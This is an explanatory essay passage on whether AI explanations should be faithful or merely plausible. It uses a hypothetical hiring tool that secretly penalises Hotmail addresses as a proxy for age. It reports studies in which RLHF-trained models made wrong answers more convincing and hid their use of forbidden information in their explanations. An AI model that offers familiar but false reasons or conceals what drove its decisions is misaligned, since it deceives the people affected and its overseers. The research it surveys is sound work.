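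Across all five kinds of explanation, people agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations (3.78 on average). But four of the five kinds contained no information about how the program worked. As with GPT-4's explanations, people overestimated how well they could spot errors.

Wardatzky and colleagues suggest presenting the program's real path in a more human way, with contrast, selection and a narrative, as Miller recommended. For *Dark Water*, the explanation could be that the program chose it over another new film because it shares a genre with *Interstellar*, if that was the difference between the two films. Their experiment didn't test such an explanation. Including one as long and readable as the invented explanations would have shown whether people object to the true reasons or only to their bare presentation.

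### Traces for readers and traces for training

Besides using reasoning traces as explanations, developers train smaller models on the traces of larger ones so that the smaller models learn to work through problems in a similar way. Siddhant Bhambri, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati asked in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) whether the traces that people find easiest to understand are also the best for this training.

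Researchers trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions about a given text, using four kinds of reasoning trace: DeepSeek R1's original traces, summaries of those traces, post-hoc explanations, and verifiably correct step-by-step solutions generated by a program. They also asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was.

R1's own traces produced the best-performing models, but people rated them the least interpretable. The exam participants in Palod and colleagues' study also called R1's traces helpful less often than any other kind of explanation. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri and colleagues report that people rated these traces 3.39 out of 5 on average for interpretability and 4.59 for the mental effort of reading them, so people found them tiring more than incomprehensible.

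The related paper also questions whether a trace has to be correct to be useful in training, because training models on solutions with wrong steps but the right final answer did not consistently make them less accurate. If a model can benefit from a trace whose steps are wrong, its improvement is not evidence that the trace makes sense as an argument. But a reader who follows the steps to decide whether to believe the answer needs them to be right.

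The two goals therefore differ, but these experiments don't show that they conflict. They would conflict if making a trace easier to read made it worse for training. The four kinds of trace differed in length, wording and content, so R1's may have worked best because they contained more intermediate steps, and people may have disliked them because they were long and repetitive. To test for a conflict, researchers could reword the traces more clearly without removing any steps, then train a model on each version.

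Developers can train a model on one text and show users another, and Bhambri and colleagues recommend treating the two separately. This solves the problem for training, but it doesn't make the text users see faithful to how the model reached its answer. R1's traces may already leave out what decided the answer, and a summary of such a trace would leave it out too.

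## Which explanation to give when the familiar one is not the faithful one

An imaginary company uses an AI tool to sort applications for a project manager's job. The tool scores each CV out of 100, and recruiters see only those that score at least 70. Ruth, who is 56, scores 62. The company trained the tool on its past hiring decisions. It had hired few applicants with Hotmail addresses, and most applicants with those addresses were older. Changing Ruth's address to Gmail, with everything else the same, raises her score to 74. Adding five years of experience with large projects raises it only to 64.

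The tool also writes a reason for each rejection. Ruth's is "Limited experience with large projects", which a recruiter might have written. The faithful explanation is that she has a Hotmail address, which no recruiter would cite. The address is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for another piece of information, probably her age. Researchers disagree about what matters most in an explanation, and so about what the company should tell her.

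### Putting faithfulness first

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human approval is no evidence of faithfulness. A panel of recruiters would surely prefer the reason about experience, but their preference reflects how recruiters think and is no evidence of how the tool works. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare a system's explanations with ones people wrote for the same cases. Explanations must also account for the system's mistakes, but people's reasons describe what it should have done.

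They found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing them.

| Assumption | What would count against an explanation of Ruth's score |
|---|---|
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | A copy of the tool that gives every CV the same score comes with a different reason for Ruth's |
| A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs is reasoning similarly | An applicant with a nearly identical CV and score gets a different reason |
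| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Changing the part the explanation cites makes little difference to the score |

The reason about experience fails the last of these tests, since five more years add only two points.

Jacovi and Goldberg ask only that an explanation be faithful enough for its purpose. An explanation could meet this standard for one task or group of inputs but not for another. They leave it to other researchers to work out how to measure this.

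Language models make this measurement harder. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change its answer. It may also still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers delete every word that expresses a feeling. If Ruth's tool is a language model, a single rise from 62 to 74 could be due to chance. The company should run both versions of her CV many times and try the same change on other applicants' CVs. The recruiters' opinion can't replace this test, even though the extra runs make it more expensive.

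A harder objection is that the faithful explanation may not help anyone. If the company tells Ruth only that she has a Hotmail address, she will probably think it is a computer error.

### Putting the listener first

In *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) propose Explanatory AI, which answers "Why does this make sense?" where explainable AI answers "How did the AI decide?" If the AI recommended lowering a patient's dose, the explanation would be that her blood pressure has been good for a month and her kidneys are getting weaker. In this first version of the proposal, "contextual plausibility" takes priority over strict correspondence with the algorithm.

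The best argument for giving the familiar explanation is that people ask for explanations to understand something and act on it. Sometimes the AI system has made no decision for the explanation to be faithful to. For example, a new nurse who asks why staff turn stroke patients every two hours wants to know about pressure sores, and an answer based on medical knowledge is all she needs.

Meske and colleagues support the proposal with interviews and observation of six nursing staff in Germany. The staff wanted plain language, videos and explanations that sound like advice from a colleague. Nobody asked how the model worked, and the researchers took this as confirmation that faithfulness was not users' main concern. But the planned system was meant to guide untrained carers through their work, not to make decisions about them, so Ruth has more reason than they do to ask how a model works. Some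 staff also wanted help phrasing their records, which can serve as evidence after a complaint. A recruiter might likewise welcome "limited experience with large projects" as an explanation to use if a candidate complains, but the company would then be defending itself with a reason that didn't decide the case.

If you ask why a recommendation makes sense, you also assume that it does. Ruth's rejection doesn't make sense, but a language model told to justify it will cite something in her CV as the reason.

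In an expanded 2026 version, Meske and colleagues distinguish five criteria that an explanation may have to meet. Applying them to Ruth gives the following results.

| Criterion | "Limited experience with large projects" | "You have a Hotmail address" |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: makes sense to the user | Yes | No |
| Fidelity: matches what decided the outcome | No | Yes |
| Truthfulness: is factually correct | Yes, if she has run only small projects | Yes |
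| Domain validity: fits professional knowledge | Yes | No |
| Actionability: supports a responsible decision | No | Yes, for anyone who understands it |

The familiar reason can be true of Ruth without being the reason she was rejected. The expanded version of the proposal lets an explanation leave out details but not give reasons that the underlying decision doesn't support, so the company could not send Ruth the reason about experience. The remaining dispute with Jacovi and Goldberg is mostly about how much an explanation may leave out.

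### Asking more of machines than of people

A human recruiter could also have rejected Ruth because of her age and written "limited experience", perhaps sincerely. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour much as an observer would, by naming a plausible cause.

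*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence of this kind and argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that supports the claim about overestimation. Bonezzi and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. Some US states make companies explain the steps of their hiring algorithms, while recruiters don't have to explain every decision.

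In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces Zerilli and colleagues' case to two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that these systems should be more transparent.

The argument works against anyone who would replace the tool with a recruiter without checking anything. If the tool were fairer than the recruiters, rejecting it because nobody can follow every calculation would harm applicants. But the second premise doesn't follow from the first. A recruiter who hides age discrimination behind a remark about experience is acting wrongly, and the company can't defend its tool by saying the tool does the same.

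People can also make some allowance for human misreports because they know what other people are like. Ruth has heard of age discrimination, so she may suspect it when a recruiter mentions her experience. Nothing she knows about recruiters would make her suspect that her email address played a part. Hill's own, similar objection is that AI systems are worrying because they are opaque in a very different way from people. A familiar explanation hides this difference and encourages Ruth to look for the wrong kind of mistake.

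It is also easier to find out what the tool did than what a recruiter did. The company can score Ruth's CV again with one detail changed, but a recruiter would remember having seen it. Researchers test employers by sending out matched applications, but this usually reveals a general bias, not why one person was rejected. It is therefore reasonable to ask more of the tool when the extra check is easy. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, but only for two kinds of situation.

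### A human form with tested content

An explanation can follow human norms, as Miller recommended, and still report what the system did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that it must take account of how people think. People assume some purpose behind an explanation, which the paper calls social attribution. If the system works differently from what they assume, a technically faithful explanation can still mislead them.

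Their example is a program in two parts. A selector highlights words in a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. The highlights can hide the real reason for the classification, although researchers had called them faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. Suppose a reviewer praises a film about the history of Iran and is "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose also that the selector has learned that the word "Iran" goes with negative reviews, and that people don't give a country as their reason. It can then base its decision on "Iran" but highlight "disappointed", and the predictor will also wrongly classify the review as negative. A selector could do the same with Ruth's application, by basing its decision on her address and highlighting a phrase about small projects.

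The two researchers also tested whether highlights could carry hidden signals. They trained another program to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that judged film reviews, it guessed correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On another task it did hardly better than chance. The result shows that readers can't be sure the highlighted words themselves determined the decision, though it doesn't prove that any predictor used their positions.

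Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a different order, which they call predict-select-verify. The program classifies the whole text, highlights words as evidence for its decision, and checks that those words alone lead to the same decision. Readers who take the highlighted words as supporting evidence are then right. Jacovi and Goldberg also want the evidence to be contrastive, meaning that it shows why the program made this decision rather than another.

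This would not necessarily expose the problem with Ruth's application. A phrase about small projects might score below 70 by itself and so pass the check, although her address made the difference. Jacovi and Goldberg promise only that the selected words support the decision, not that they include everything that influenced it. The company would still have to change the address and look at the score. It could then write to Ruth:

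"Your application scored 62, and our recruiters see those that score 70 or more. With a Gmail address instead of a Hotmail address, it would have scored 74. Five more years of experience with large projects would have raised it only to 64. Your email address is not evidence of your ability, and we are checking whether our tool uses it as a sign of age."

This explanation is contrastive, leaves out most of the CV and is easy to read, and every number in it comes from a test. The remark about age is less certain, so the letter presents it as a suspicion. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence from its interpretation and calls social attribution a "double-edged sword" because it can make an interpretation more plausible without making it more faithful. Here the score of 74 is evidence, while "the tool prefers younger people"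 would be an interpretation. The company would have to test that interpretation, for example by changing the year Ruth graduated.

Few companies would want to send this letter, since it could help Ruth sue them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that persuading people is often the explainer's goal, not the listener's. They therefore regard the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, since it can turn a system's innocent mistake into something like a lie.

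### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations are actionable, that is, whether they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They still want explanations to be faithful, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Ruth might spend five years on large projects because of the false explanation and still score only 64. With the faithful one, she could open a new email account and apply again the same day.

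Switching to Gmail would help Ruth but leave the tool just as unfair to everyone else with an old address. A study that counted how many applicants got through on their second attempt would still rate "use Gmail" as an excellent explanation. The company, however, needs to learn from the explanation that the tool may be using age. Removing addresses from the data may not be enough, since the tool could rely on graduation years instead. Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who is acting, so researchers would have to study applicants, recruiters and developers separately.

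Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest that a language model could leave the decision to people and give them arguments to evaluate. A recruiter could check the arguments for and against Ruth by reading her CV, without knowing how the model produced them. This avoids much of the problem, as long as every application reaches a recruiter. Even then, the model might write weaker arguments for people with Hotmail addresses, and nobody would notice from reading one application at a time. Their paper is an opinion piece, and they haven't tested these proposals.

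### What models learn from approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the language model to get high scores from it. If people prefer the explanation "limited experience" to "Hotmail address", the language model learns to write about experience, but nothing in this process trains it to stop using the address.

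In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the related question of whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one for this task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. Experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

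| Training | Rise in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training on approval barely made the models more accurate. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were one of the few signs of error that people noticed without knowing the subject, and training on approval seems to remove them.

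When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward was the cause, not training in general. But the models were small even for 2024, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two simplest tests as a stand-in for human judgement. They also measured whether outputs were correct, not whether the arguments were faithful.

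*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied faithfulness directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In another task, they told it to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about, say, a toolmaker, without relying on stereotypes about professions. To check whether the model used the forbidden information anyway, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or "toolmaker" with "person".

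The model used the solution in the book even before any further training. In one comparison, having the solution raised its accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations that mentioned using it differed by only 1.6 points. The reward model discouraged honest explanations by scoring correct answers lower when the explanation admitted to using the book.

The researchers then had the reward model pick the best of up to 16 responses.

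| | Single response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: correct answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: explanation admits using the book | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotypical answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: explanation acknowledges the profession | 23.3% | 30.3% |

Some of the gain in algebra may be legitimate, since a good reward model can recognise a correct solution. The pronoun task is closer to Ruth's case. The model gave stereotypical answers more often, although it had been told to avoid them, and its acknowledgements of this rose by less than half as much. Training the model on the reward model's preferences had a similar effect. In seven of eight comparisons, the model relied more on the forbidden information, without a matching rise in how often it acknowledged this.

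Ferreira and colleagues propose showing the reward model what happens when the forbidden information is replaced. The reward model can then penalise an explanation that hides the influence, and this made misleading explanations less common in their two tasks. In Ruth's case, whoever rates the explanation would also see that her application scored 74 with a Gmail address. But somebody would first have to think of testing the address, whereas the researchers knew which information to replace because they had put it there.

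### What courts and developers require

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case similar to the bank loan applicant's (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Under the EU's data protection law, people subject to such decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this right entitles them to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

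The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be. If Ruth lived in the EU and the tool rejected her without a recruiter's involvement, the letter with the three scores would fit this description well. The original reason would be understandable but would not describe what the tool did with her data. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

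The ruling doesn't specify which change in the data to report. If every five years of experience adds two points, the company could truthfully write that 20 more years would have brought Ruth to 70. That would follow the suggestion about different data, but it would conceal the role of her address and would hardly be an honest account of the principles the tool applied.

AI developers have also published rules for how their models should describe themselves. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to deceive people about itself or its reasoning. It also wants the reasoning Claude writes before an answer to reflect what drives its behaviour. By default, OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding something that would materially change what the user believes.

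The companies train their models towards these standards, but that doesn't show that the models meet them. A rule against lying also covers only part of the problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku said that it had carried the 1, it may have had no access to the method it had used, and so may not have been hiding anything. Ruth's tool could likewise give the reason about experience without any representation of the part her address played. Anthropic's demand that written reasoning reflect the real reasoning is stricter, because a model can fail to meet it without intending to deceive anyone. Checking whether a model meets it requires the same kind of test as the one on Ruth's CV.
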